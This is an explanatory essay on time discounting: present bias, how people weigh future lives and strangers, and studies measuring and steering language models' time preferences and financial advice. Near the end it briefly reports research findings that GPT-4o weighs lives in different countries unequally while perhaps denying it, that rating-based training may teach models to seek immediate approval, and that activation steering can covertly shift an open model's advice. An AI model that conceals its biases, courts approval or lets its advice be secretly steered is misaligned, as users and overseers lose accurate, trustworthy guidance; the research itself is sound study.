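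Enke and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic choices about money are errors to reduce, not preferences for policy to accommodate. But treating those errors as present bias and correcting for it gives the right values only under some discounting models. In the mirrors, a system that set β to 1 and kept δ at 0.96 would happen to get every value right. A system that used the one-parameter hyperbola and set k to 0 would value $50 at $50 after 84 shrinkings, when it is worth $1.62. Both systems would also misunderstand the person, and might offer a commitment device to someone who needs a calculator.

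A value learner should therefore do the arithmetic, show the person the result and ask again. The person may become less patient about distant money, since people overvalued the payments that had shrunk many times. The value learner should also be slow to recommend patience in general. Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient, and they might follow advice to be less patient just as readily.

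### Evidence that the present has a pull of its own

People in these experiments do seem to give immediate money some extra weight, but much less than the shape of their discount curves suggests. Enke and colleagues moved both payments back by four or six months, so that the earlier one was no longer immediate, and kept the gap between them the same. People's implied annual impatience fell by about 4 percentage points. Difficulty does not explain this drop, because the same change raised implied impatience by about 4 points in the mirrors, and the drop in the delay questions was no larger among people who doubted their answers.

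Choices about money are a poor test of temptation, because someone who takes $50 today may not spend it until next month. Researchers have therefore turned to unpleasant work, food and other things that people experience at a particular time. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* combines 86 studies and, after correcting for selective reporting, estimates β at 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards the estimate is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias is stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for rewards such as food.

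The difference is large in practice. With a β of 0.938, a person who otherwise doesn't discount would wait a day to get $107 instead of $100. With a β of 0.75, they would wait for a pleasure only if it were at least a third greater than the one they could have now.

In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) reviewed 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a budget between dates, and also found present bias on average. The type of reward explained the most variation between studies, but its effect weakened when they corrected for selective reporting.

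Most effort experiments may understate present bias. Researchers usually ask people to choose in advance and again on the day, then carry out one of the choices at random, so people choosing on the day don't know whether their choice will count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and included a decision whose consequence was both immediate and certain. Present bias was far greater for that decision. Temptation would explain this well, but so would a particular preference for certainty.

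The averages also hide large differences between people. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, designed experiments to separate people who change their minds over time from those whose choices merely depart from a constant discount rate. Callender complained that most experiments ignore this distinction. At least half of Halevy's subjects were time-consistent, so a system that applied an average β to everyone would correct many people whose choices were already consistent over time.

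### When a change of mind proves nothing

People may be consistent even when they change their minds in a predictable direction. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, workers chose a free snack a week ahead, then got a surprise chance to choose again on the day. About 50 per cent chose a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20 per cent did on the day.

*Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows how people without present bias could produce these figures. Suppose that on 80 per cent of days a worker would enjoy the unhealthy snack more, by 1 unit. On the other 20 per cent they have overeaten and would enjoy the healthy one more, by 5 units. A worker who doesn't know which kind of day is coming should order the healthy snack, because the expected gain from choosing the unhealthy one instead is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2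 units. On most days they will then want the unhealthy one. If 38 per cent of workers are in this position and the rest already know how they will feel, 50 per cent will order healthy snacks in advance and 20 per cent will want them on the day.

Strack and Taubinsky also describe a person who plans to divide a task equally between two dates, but on average does only 45 per cent of it on the first date. This behaviour is consistent with values of β from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the person learns between the two decisions and how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. A β of 8.17 would mean a very large bias towards the future.

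They prove that choices of this kind, between more and less of one thing, can rule out consistency only if people rank some pair of options one way in advance and *always* rank it the other way later. They know of no experiment that has found this. This weakens the test in which the woman decides about her savings a month ahead. If she saves more often when she decides ahead, the reason may be that she is tempted on the day, or that she learns each month what she needs the money for.

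### Who pays for a lock?

Someone who chooses hyperbolically only because they are still learning has no reason to restrict their own choices, so demand for commitment devices could show whether hyperbolic choice is a preference or a response to uncertainty. Gabaix and Laibson think the evidence favours uncertainty. They see few products that people buy only for commitment, apart from personal trainers and apps that block websites, and they report that most experiments find only weak demand for commitment.

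But present-biased people who don't foresee their own bias wouldn't pay to restrict their later choices either, so weak demand for such restrictions fits both accounts. Only strong demand would count against Gabaix and Laibson's.

Some people accept commitments that a good forecaster would refuse. In one workplace experiment, workers could set themselves a target that reduced their pay if they missed it and added nothing if they met it. They did so 36 per cent of the time, and those who did produced about 6 per cent more.

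Later work on gyms gives reason to doubt that such choices reveal a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that committed them to going more often, with no financial reward. Many accepted, and they exercised significantly more. But the researchers also offered contracts for going *less* often, and about half of the people who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. A self-control problem would not easily explain wanting both.

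Whether people took a contract also had little to do with how time-inconsistent they were or thought they were. When Carrera and colleagues gave some people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. It should have risen if people wanted the contracts because they knew they were inconsistent. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts made people worse off overall, and that a simple subsidy for each visit would have changed behaviour as much, more efficiently.

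So if the woman asks for a lock on her savings, that is weaker evidence of temptation than it seems. Her assistant could check by also offering her a lock that stops her from saving too much. If she wants only the first lock, temptation is a much better explanation than confusion.

If temptation is the explanation, better information won't resolve the conflict between the woman's plans and her spending. The assistant then has to side with one or ask her to choose, and the arguments for and against correcting present bias apply in full.

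### An experiment on one person

The four explanations predict different results, so an assistant that saw the woman every payday could test them by changing one thing at a time and observing her choices.

| What the assistant does | Doubts about collecting | Blurred forecast | Hard arithmetic | Pull of the present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees the later payment | More patient | No change | No change | No change |
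| Shows her in detail what the later benefit would be like | No change | Usually more patient | No change | No change |
| Does the calculations for her | No change | No change | Closer to a constant discount rate | No change |
| Asks on the day instead of a month ahead | No steady change | No steady change | No steady change | Less patient |

The last comparison needs care because her circumstances will vary from month to month, as the snack example shows. Strack and Taubinsky find that researchers can measure time inconsistency if people can price their choices in something they value equally at both decisions, such as money far in the future. The assistant could ask how much money, payable in a year, would persuade her to give up a payday purchase. She will want the purchase more in some months than in others, but if she is consistent and her expectations are accurate, the price she names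 a month ahead will equal the average of the prices she names on the day.

If she is present-biased, she values the purchase in full on the day, while β still reduces the value of next year's money. Her prices on the day will then be higher by a factor of 1/β. If her price is $40 one month before and averages $50 on the day, her β is 0.8.

The consistent snack-choosers would pass this test. In advance they prefer the healthy snack by 0.2 units, and on the day their average preference is the same, although most of them then want the other snack.

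The test would fail if the woman learned during the month that she was about to lose her job, since next year's money would then be worth more to her. The assistant would also have to guarantee that some of her payday choices will be carried out, because Reddinger's result suggests that she may be less tempted by a purchase she might not get. Before it estimates β, it should guarantee the payment, describe the benefit and do the arithmetic, or it may mistake her caution and confusion for temptation.

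## Do people who neglect descendants discount time or social distance?

Surveys about saving lives suggest that most of people's neglect of their descendants does not come from present bias and would remain if a system removed that bias.

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone. Each household chose between two pollution programmes with the same cost. One would save 100 lives now, and the other would save a different number of lives 5 to 100 years later. By varying the numbers, the researchers estimated that the median person would treat one life saved today as equal to about 6 lives saved in 25 years, or about 44 saved in 100 years. Even when the later programme would save 7,000 people in 100 years, 47 per cent chose to save 100 people now.

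Present bias can explain only a little of this, because β applies just once, however long the delay. With the average β of 0.75 for rewards other than money, removing the bias would lower the 44 lives only to 33.

Such figures matter to regulators. Resources for the Future's *Discounting Human Lives* recounts how an American appeals court overturned restrictions on asbestos products in 1991, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had discounted the costs but not the lives saved. If the public really cares so little about future lives, a regulator that follows public preferences will do much less to protect them.

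### How the question changes the answer

Many people in these surveys may not have been discounting future lives. In the Washington area, Cropper and colleagues asked those who always chose the earlier programme why they did so. About 31 per cent said technology would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15 per cent said the future was uncertain. Someone who expects a cure for cancer by 2090 can care just as much about people alive then and still think the money would do more good now. A further 32 per cent said one should live day by day, which sounds more like real discounting.

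In 2003 Shane Frederick tested how much wording matters by giving 401 people different versions of a question about saving lives across generations. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one version, in which people could save 300 lives in their own generation or 100 lives in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty per cent chose the even split. Anyone who gave later generations even slightly less weight should have saved all 300 lives in their own.

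Cropper and colleagues' question compares anonymous deaths now with anonymous deaths in a distant year, so people think about what might change in the meantime. Frederick's version mentions people's children and grandchildren and includes an option that leaves them with nothing, so people think about fairness. In many of his versions, respondents showed no preference for people alive now. But the 80 per cent didn't necessarily give every generation equal weight. Someone who cared only about the total number of lives would have had no reason to prefer either programme, since both save 300.

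Graham and colleagues put similar questions to nearly 10,000 British adults in face-to-face interviews. Each person chose between three health policies that would each save 6 million lives, or three flood policies that would each prevent 600 disastrous floods. The bracketed numbers in the table are the benefits to people's own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's, in millions of lives saved or hundreds of floods prevented.

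| Question | Mostly own generation (3, 2, 1) | Only later generations (0, 3, 3) | Third policy | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, with an equal third policy (2, 2, 2) | 13% | 26% | 54% | 8% |
| Lives, with a rising third policy (1, 2, 3) | 23% | 22% | 51% | 5% |
| Floods, with an equal third policy (2, 2, 2) | 29% | 26% | 40% | 6% |
| Floods, with a rising third policy (1, 2, 3) | 32% | 21% | 40% | 8% |

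Since the totals are equal, anyone who discounted later generations at a steady rate, however low, should have chosen the policy that most favoured their own generation. In each version, only a minority did.

We shouldn't infer exact weights from these answers. The third policy was about as popular when it gave most to the grandchildren as when it gave everyone the same, so many people may have chosen it because it looked like a compromise between the other two. Some may also have wanted to sound unselfish to an interviewer. And the policies covered only the next two generations, so someone could choose generously and still care little about people living in 2300.

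Parents in both surveys may have been looking after their children, although the results seem to conflict. In the American survey, Cropper and colleagues found that people with children at home discounted lives more steeply when the later programme was at least 25 years away. A programme that saves lives now protects those children while they are young. In the British survey, Graham and colleagues found that people who had never been responsible for a child were more likely than those who had raised children to favour their own generation, at least when lives were at stake. The later policies in that survey were the ones that most helped "your children's generation". If parents were looking after their children in both cases, their choices depended more on who would benefit than on when.

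### Uncertainty, distance and the number of lives

People might also give future lives less weight because they doubt that anything done now will help. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, separated this doubt from distance by telling people exactly how likely each rescue was to succeed. Their six preregistered studies included 5,095 Americans.

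Law and colleagues asked people to choose between a 50 per cent chance of saving someone in a future generation and a varying chance of saving someone alive today. From these choices, they found the chance of saving the living person that people valued as much as the 50 per cent chance of saving the future one. They then repeated the task with ten future people instead of one.

| When the future people live | Equivalent chance of saving one person today: one future person | Equivalent chance of saving one person today: ten future people |
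|---|---|---|
| In 100 years | 36.5% | 42.7% |
| In 1,000 years | 28.5% | 37.1% |
| In 10,000 years | 24.1% | 32.2% |
| In 100,000 years | 21.8% | 29.6% |

People were more likely to help future generations when success was more certain, but at the same odds they still preferred to save someone alive today. Dividing 36.5 by 50 suggests that people gave someone living 100 years from now 73 per cent of the weight they gave someone alive today. The same calculation gives 44 per cent for someone living 100,000 years from now.

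The answers are hard to explain as discounting for each year of delay. A hyperbolic discount function that falls to 73 per cent after 100 years would fall to about 0.3 per cent after 100,000. The answers look more like a drop between people alive now and everyone later, followed by a slow decline. But 100,000 years may not feel a thousand times as long as 100, so time could still be part of the explanation.

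The results for ten people are a reason to distrust all these weights. If each person 100 years from now counted for 73 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of saving ten of them would be worth more than saving three living people for certain, so no chance of saving one living person could match it. Yet the average answer rose only from 36.5 per cent for one future person to 42.7 per cent for ten. The averages leave out people with no clear switching point, such as those who always chose to save the ten, but 317 of the 499 people in the study had one at every distance. Most people seem to have compared the percentages and paid little attention to the number of lives.

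In further experiments, Law and colleagues found evidence that people care more about the far future when they feel surer that they can affect it. They found less support for the reverse explanation, that people call the future uncertain to excuse not caring about it. So a resident who votes against a flood barrier because she doubts it will still be standing in 2150 might change her mind after reading a good engineering report. A value-learning system shouldn't record her vote as indifference to the people the barrier would protect.

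Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, asked more directly how many future generations we should have in mind when we make collective decisions. Most people belonged to a group whose average answer was about nine generations, or 225 years at 25 years per generation, which falls just short of the year 2300. A smaller group, whose concern for future people was high and didn't decline with distance, gave an average of about nineteen. For government decisions, the averages were about eight and fourteen.

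Individual answers varied widely around the averages. In the larger group, the standard deviation was about 17 generations, nearly twice the average, so a few very high answers must have raised the average. The question also opened with the statement that protecting the world for future generations is a universal value, which may have encouraged higher answers.

In two related studies, Law and colleagues found that people's reported feelings of obligation and concern fell almost to zero after about fifty generations, or 1,250 years. That conflicts with the 44 per cent weight for people 100,000 years away. The difference probably comes from the method again. One of these studies gave people 100 points of concern to divide between generations, so any concern for distant people had to be taken from nearer ones. A system would infer very different values depending on which kind of question it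 learned from.

### Greene's case for social distance

Psychologists measure how much people care about others with a task much like the one for delay. Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Social discounting and delay discounting*, asked how much money people would give up so that someone else could receive a fixed amount, usually $75. People give up less as the recipient becomes less close to them, following the hyperbola $75/(1 + kN), where N is the recipient's place on a list from the giver's closest companion to acquaintances. With k = 0.05, someone would give up about $71 for the first person on the list and $12.50 for the hundredth, even though both would be paid on the same day.

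Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that discounting by social distance explains people's attitudes to future generations better than time preference does. People do seem to prefer their own pleasures sooner and their own pains later. But people in 2300 will also be strangers to us, and Greene thinks people's choices most plausibly reflect caring less about strangers rather than less about later dates.

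Some economists want the discount rate to reflect people's actual preferences, but Greene argues that a pure time preference misdescribes those preferences. Others want to base the rate on moral argument. Greene responds that social closeness is a better reason to weight people unequally than the time at which they live. This view resembles Mogensen's case for kinship. Researchers can now measure social discounting as a rate, so Greene thinks economists could use it in place of time preference.

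We could tell the two explanations apart by varying who benefits and when. Suppose a woman can pay to spare someone a painful illness.

| Who benefits | If she discounts only for time | If she discounts only for social distance |
|---|---|---|
| Her grandson, this year | Full weight | High weight |
| Her grandson, in fifty years | Low weight | High weight |
| A stranger, this year | Full weight | Low weight |
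| A stranger, in fifty years | Low weight | Low weight |

Cropper and colleagues' survey compared strangers living today with strangers living in the future. Greene's social distance explanation works for that survey only if living strangers feel closer than unborn ones, because otherwise people should have given both groups equal weight. Cropper and colleagues suggested that people may feel less kinship with anonymous people in the future than with anonymous people today.

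*Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* offers some support for this. It reports that people rank future generations below even marginalized groups of living people, and below non-human outgroups. Greene could say that the unborn are the most socially distant strangers. But a critic could equally say that living outgroups are about as socially distant as anyone can be, so the remaining difference must come from time.

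A small online survey of 138 people fits Greene's view better. *Discounting Beyond Death* suggests that people give each generation less weight as their connection to it weakens, but that the weight stops falling once they regard its members as strangers. If people were discounting for time, the weight would keep falling with every century.

The largest test so far is a preregistered experiment with 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. In *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026) measured how steeply each student discounted for social distance, for delay and for generations, and how concerned each was about future generations in general. Students who discounted less for social distance or for delay also discounted less for generations and expressed more concern. Social discounting predicted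 both outcomes better than delay discounting did.

This is good evidence for Greene's view, though it doesn't rule out time preference, which also predicted both outcomes. Social discounting could be the better predictor and still be a weak one. The comparison may also favour it because the social task and the questions about future generations both concern generosity to other people, while delay tasks usually concern one's own money. A generous student would therefore look patient with future generations even if distance of any kind had little effect on their choices. Researchers could address this problem by asking the same students about their relatives and about strangers, at both early and late dates, as in the table above.

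Other evidence suggests that time matters in itself. Cropper and colleagues also offered people $10,000 now or a larger sum in five or ten years. Those who always took the $10,000 discounted future lives more steeply than others did. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* reports that people feel less distress at another person's suffering when it is in the future, and give less to a charity that helps people later than to a similar one that helps people now. Greene and colleagues (2021) tested the related claim that people care whether a pleasure or pain is past or future only when it is their own. They found no such difference between people's own experiences and other people's.

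Social distance therefore seems to explain more of the neglect than time does, but not all of it. The distinction matters when someone alive today will benefit much later. If a vaccine for a toddler would prevent an illness at sixty, a system acting for the child's parents would give that benefit little weight if it had learned to discount for time, but nearly full weight if it had learned to discount for social distance.

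### Choosing the evidence

A value-learning system could look for concern about descendants in people's wills, votes and survey answers, but all three also reflect other motives.

A will shows who someone wants to benefit, and giving money away while they could still enjoy it shows that they will sacrifice something to do so. But many people leave money only because they died before they could spend it, or because they kept savings in case they needed care. Others may use an inheritance to reward a relative who looked after them. Because the money usually goes to children and grandchildren, a will can be good evidence of how much someone cares about their family but almost no evidence of how much they care about people in 2300.

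Votes on climate policy and nuclear waste can cover much longer periods, but voters also benefit from some of these policies themselves. *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* (2007) reports that Europeans' concern about the environmental harm from petrol declined steadily with age, and attributes this largely to self-interest. Gazmararian (2024), in *Valuing the Future*, compared new parents with otherwise similar people and found that parenthood raised support for addressing climate change by 4.3 percentage points, partly because parents looked further ahead. This increase may reflect concern for one child rather than for later generations.

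Voters may also care more about future generations than their votes suggest. Law reports that Americans care substantially about them but underestimate how much other Americans do, which can reduce support for long-term policies. Someone who thinks nobody else will pay for a sea wall may vote against it because they expect the project to fail.

Survey questions can isolate the trade-off more cleanly if the system asks in several ways. It should state how likely each programme is to work, say whether the deaths could be prevented later by other means, and ask about living strangers as well as future ones. It should also vary the number of lives, because if a person gives the same answer for one life as for ten, the system has learned very little about the weight they give to each.

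A person's own spending is the worst source of evidence about how much they value their descendants, though it is the easiest to collect. It shows only how they discount their own future well-being. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) separates this from discounting other people's well-being. The thirty-year-old who gives her well-being at seventy a weight of 30 per cent discounts it by about 3 per cent a year. If a system extended that rate to 2300, it would give a person alive then about 1/4,200 of the weight it gives her. But she might care deeply about her descendants and little about her own old age, or the reverse.

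Cropper and colleagues' results give little support for using people's spending to infer how they value later generations. Over five years, the median discount rate was 20 per cent for money and about 17 per cent for lives. But the rates for lives varied about twice as much from person to person, so someone's attitude to money would be a poor guide to their attitude to other people's lives. Most people who would benefit from a programme within five or ten years are also already alive, so the similar medians are weak evidence about later generations.

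### A value, a bias or an injustice

Designers who want to correct present bias have no grounds for also correcting discounting by social distance, because someone who gives nothing to people in the twenty-fourth century usually hasn't broken a plan to give. The designers' system would help this person save for retirement but leave their neglect of descendants unchanged.

Designers who want a system to respect people's impatience can treat caring less about socially distant people as one of their users' values, at least for personal gifts such as bequests. Like favoring relatives, this is much harder to defend when the system advises a government.

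Designers who rely on considered judgement would treat discounting for social distance as a value if people still endorse it after reflection, and otherwise as a bias. Some of this discounting seems to weaken with thought. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, the gap in empathy shrank when people imagined the future suffering more vividly. Law and colleagues also persuaded people to consider more generations by pointing out how people are connected across time. But both exercises encouraged concern for the future. A fairer test would also ask people to imagine just as vividly what living people would have to give up.

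Those who would give future people equal weight, apart from any partiality to family they allow, consider the neglect unjust whether it comes from time or social distance. But if Greene is right, the same attitude also leads people to give less weight to living strangers. A designer who refused to let the system learn indifference to someone born in 2280, but let it learn indifference to someone living abroad today, would have to justify treating the two differently.

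## What time preferences language models pick up in training

If designers don't address these questions, their assistant will still give the woman with the savings plan some answer when she asks about her $300. That answer will reflect patterns the model learned from human text and from the people who rated its replies. Cook, Modig and colleagues stress in *What Do LLMs Want?* that language models don't want anything, so a model's "preference" here means only a regular pattern in its answers.

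Researchers can ask a model what it would choose for itself, what a user should do, or how to weigh people alive now against people born later. The answers may differ. For example, a model might choose a smaller, immediate reward for itself but advise a user to wait for a larger one. So far, researchers have measured models' own choices and their advice, but not how they weigh present people against future ones.

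### From forced choices to a discount function

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the answers and found the later sum at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. The weight on money at that delay is $1,000 divided by this sum.

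Suppose a model switches from $1,000 now to a later sum when that sum reaches $1,250 for a one-year delay and $2,250 for a five-year delay. Its discount weights are then 0.8 at one year and 0.44 at five. A hyperbola with a k of about 0.021 per month fits both. An exponential curve that fits the one-year weight falls to 0.33 at five years, so it wrongly predicts a switch at about $3,050.

GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbola closely but an exponential curve badly. Across models, the hyperbola fitted better as capability increased. Mazeika and colleagues took this trend to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but a close fit doesn't show how steep the curve is. A model whose answers fitted a hyperbola perfectly, with a discount parameter k of 1 per month, would give money five years away only 1/61 of the weight of money now. Mazeika and colleagues also left models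 without a consistent discount curve out of the main analysis.

A hyperbolic curve also doesn't show that a model would reverse its choices, for the reason Callender gave about people questioned on a single date. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a more direct test, in which a model chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, then chooses again with both rewards moved far into the future.

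Researchers with access to a model's internal scores can skip some of the fitting. A model scores every possible next word or symbol, and its software picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this is exactly the noisy-rationality formula economists use to model choice, with α equal to 1/τ. The formula is only an approximation for people, but a model's software actually uses it, so researchers can read the scores for "A" and "B" directly.

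Buchanan and Foster studied attitudes to risk, not time, in twelve models. A model's score could change when they moved an option to another place in the menu or added a third, clearly worse option. These changes affected which option a model chose only when the original two options were nearly equal in value. This is a problem for measuring a discount rate, which requires choices between options of nearly equal value.

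### What models choose for themselves

Early language models seemed to discount the future steeply. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT models' choices implied that money received in a year was worth only about a third as much as money received now. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do.

Newer models look patient, at least on a standard questionnaire of 27 choices about money. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) estimated a discount rate, k, of 0.0016 per day for a Claude model and a Gemini model, and 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The rate for the human comparison group was 0.013. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth about $86 to the Claude and Gemini models, $80 to Qwen3-4B and $43 to a person.

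This patience disappeared when Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later payment in each question to find where the model switched. Qwen3-4B's median k was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the human figure. When they prompted it to reason step by step, they found no switching point for 17 of the 27 questions, even with later payments of up to twenty times the immediate sum. For example, the model chose $31 now over $620 in a week. When the later sum was $85, its reasoning had included inflation as a reason not to wait. A larger model from the same family, prompted to answer as a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take the same amount immediately, because waiting might help with impulse control.

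Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and varied the order of the options. The table shows how often five of the models chose the later sum.

| Model | $20,000 listed first | Later sum listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
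| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option was listed second, so the fact that it chose the later sum 55 per cent of the time overall doesn't show that it was nearly indifferent between the two sums.

Even the consistent answers may not reflect patience. The smallest later sum was $100,000, and $20,000 would have to earn about 18 per cent a year to grow to that in nine and a half years. An impatient person who could borrow at a lower rate should also choose the $100,000 and borrow against it to spend some early. A model that had learned ordinary financial advice would give the same answer without having any time preference.

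A single discount rate may be meaningless for many models. The most basic check is whether a model chooses the later sum more often when the premium is larger and less often when the delay is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' answers didn't follow this pattern.

None of these models received any money or had to wait for it. People answering hypothetical questions have waited for things before, but a model answers a question about ten years as quickly as one about an hour. People's present bias is also much stronger for food and effort than for money, and the tests offered nothing comparably tempting. They therefore can't show whether a model has anything like β.

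### Changing the answers with prompts and steering

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions could make twelve models more or less patient. They first told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, or gave it a role, such as a man, a woman, an AI, a finance minister or someone living through a disaster. They then gave it a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked where in the list it would first choose the later payment. They converted the answer to a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

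The largest possible difference between the future-oriented and present-oriented answers was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. These two models also chose more patiently as a finance minister and less patiently in a disaster, and both leaned towards the future when told to act as an AI. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. No model's answers changed with whether the person lived in Iran, Europe or the United States. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while the smaller Llama model's answers were scattered.

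The test can't detect ordinary differences in patience. Someone who discounts by 5 per cent a year and someone who discounts by 40 per cent would both wait four weeks to turn 19 cents into 20. A model that becomes patient when told to is following an instruction, which reveals little about how patient it is by default. This ability is still useful in an assistant, because a user could tell it how much she cares about her old age and have it advise her accordingly.

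Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the source of these choices in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They ran the model on pairs of prompts that led to different choices, copied the activity of one component from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. This method and three others pointed to layers 17 to 35, and especially to one component in layer 24. That range covers more than half of the model's 36 layers, so the location is still rough. The same region also carries information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning, which is unrelated to time preference.

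They then tried steering, adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. The pattern came from the difference between its activity on long-term and short-term answers. Adding it at layer 22 multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, but stronger steering made the model's writing worse. In open-ended answers, steering produced talk of triage when directed towards the short term and of strategy when directed towards the long term. The pattern may therefore represent urgency as well as time.

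### What models advise users to do

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, prompts in which a user asked whether to take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. On average across the delays, the model recommended waiting only if the later sum reached about 2.7 times the earlier one.

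Steering towards the short term raised that multiple to 8.3, and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. For a ten-year delay, the two multiples differed by a factor of more than 56. Steering in a random direction had much smaller effects. These changes required a very strong intervention, and Mráz and Shenk warn that their pattern may also represent related ideas such as abstraction. Still, anyone who can modify an open model could make its advice far more or less patient without changing the user's question.

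*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about advice, because it uses questions from ordinary people. Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write prompts asking for help with spending, saving and investing. They then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year of their adult lives, and worked out how patient someone would have to be to save that much by choice.

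The answer was an annual discount factor of 1.034. A factor above 1 means that next year's well-being counts for more than this year's. Over forty years, 1.034 compounds to 3.8, so a thirty-year-old's well-being at seventy would count almost four times as much as her well-being now. The thirty-year-old in the earlier examples gave well-being at seventy a weight of 0.3. Gemini 3 Flash's advice implied a factor of 1.054, and GPT-5.6 Terra's implied 1.032.

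These figures depend heavily on the prompt. Choukhmane and colleagues also wrote a prompt that gave full details of the person's finances and asked for professional advice in the person's best interest. With that prompt, GPT-5.2's implied factor fell to 0.990, which gives well-being at seventy a weight of 0.67. In the users' own prompts, mentioning financial hardship lowered the recommended saving rate by about 10 percentage points.

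The model may simply be repeating rules of thumb. Nearly a third of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10 per cent, and more than 98 per cent of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4 per cent of assets, a common rule among financial advisers. It also told people who lost their jobs to cut their spending by about half, in line with their income, even when they had enough savings to avoid this, whereas a patient planner would have used the savings. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may also recommend high saving rates because people usually save less than they are told to. A discount factor above 1 therefore fairly summarises how much the model tells people to save, but it is not good evidence that the model has a consistent time preference.

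None of these studies compares a model's own choices with its advice about the same sums. Qwen3-32B gave impatient advice and GPT-5.2 gave patient advice, but this might be due to differences between the models or between the questions they were asked. Asking which of two offers to accept is very different from asking how much to save this year.

### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to act as an assistant, often using human ratings. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models before and after post-training predicted people's answers in hundreds of psychology experiments, including some on delay discounting. Post-training made the predictions worse in every type of experiment. The effect was small on average, but it grew in newer generations of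 Qwen models.

Binz and colleagues don't report discount rates, so their results don't show whether post-training makes models more or less patient. They suggest that training models to reason correctly may overwrite human biases. If so, post-training might make discounting less hyperbolic. Mazeika and colleagues found more hyperbolic discounting in more capable models, but they compared different models, not the same model before and after post-training.

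Post-training can create a default where there was none. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which tested decisions unrelated to time, a base Llama model favoured the option that fitted its developers' aims in 10 of 20 scenarios, while the post-trained version favoured it in 19.

The closest comparison on time comes from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who tested two versions of Qwen3-4B with different post-training. Without a deadline, the versions looked equally patient, and both nearly always chose a larger sum in ten years over $20,000 sooner. When the prompt set a two-year deadline, they had to use the dates, because only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The original version still chose the later sum 82 per cent of the time. The newer version did so half the time, and its answer changed every time the researchers swapped the order of the options.

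Human ratings could also make models short-sighted. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that when raters judge answers right away, models learn to seek immediate approval, which is the problem hindsight feedback tries to fix. But a model that seeks immediate approval won't necessarily give short-sighted advice. A rater may approve of a reply that recommends saving because it sounds responsible, particularly since the rater doesn't have to do the saving.

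### People not yet born

The studies that come closest to measuring how much models care about future people measure how much they care about people alive today. Mazeika and colleagues calculated how models trade off lives in different countries and found that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that most models endorse helping everyone impartially far more strongly than the public does, although larger models are closer to the public.

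A model that endorses impartiality in general might still give less weight to someone born in 2280, since GPT-4o's answers valued lives in some countries more than in others, even though it may deny this when asked directly. Researchers could test this using the same method, with dates in place of countries. They would need to state how likely each rescue was to succeed, as Law and colleagues did when they studied people. GPT-5.2's savings advice is a poor basis for inferring the answer because it is about one person's own retirement.

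### If designers take no position

An assistant whose designers ignore time preference will probably tell the woman to save. All three models that Choukhmane and colleagues tested gave similar advice, and if she followed it exactly, she would save as though her later years mattered more than her present ones. None of the four positions recommends that, since even temporal neutrality gives every year equal weight.

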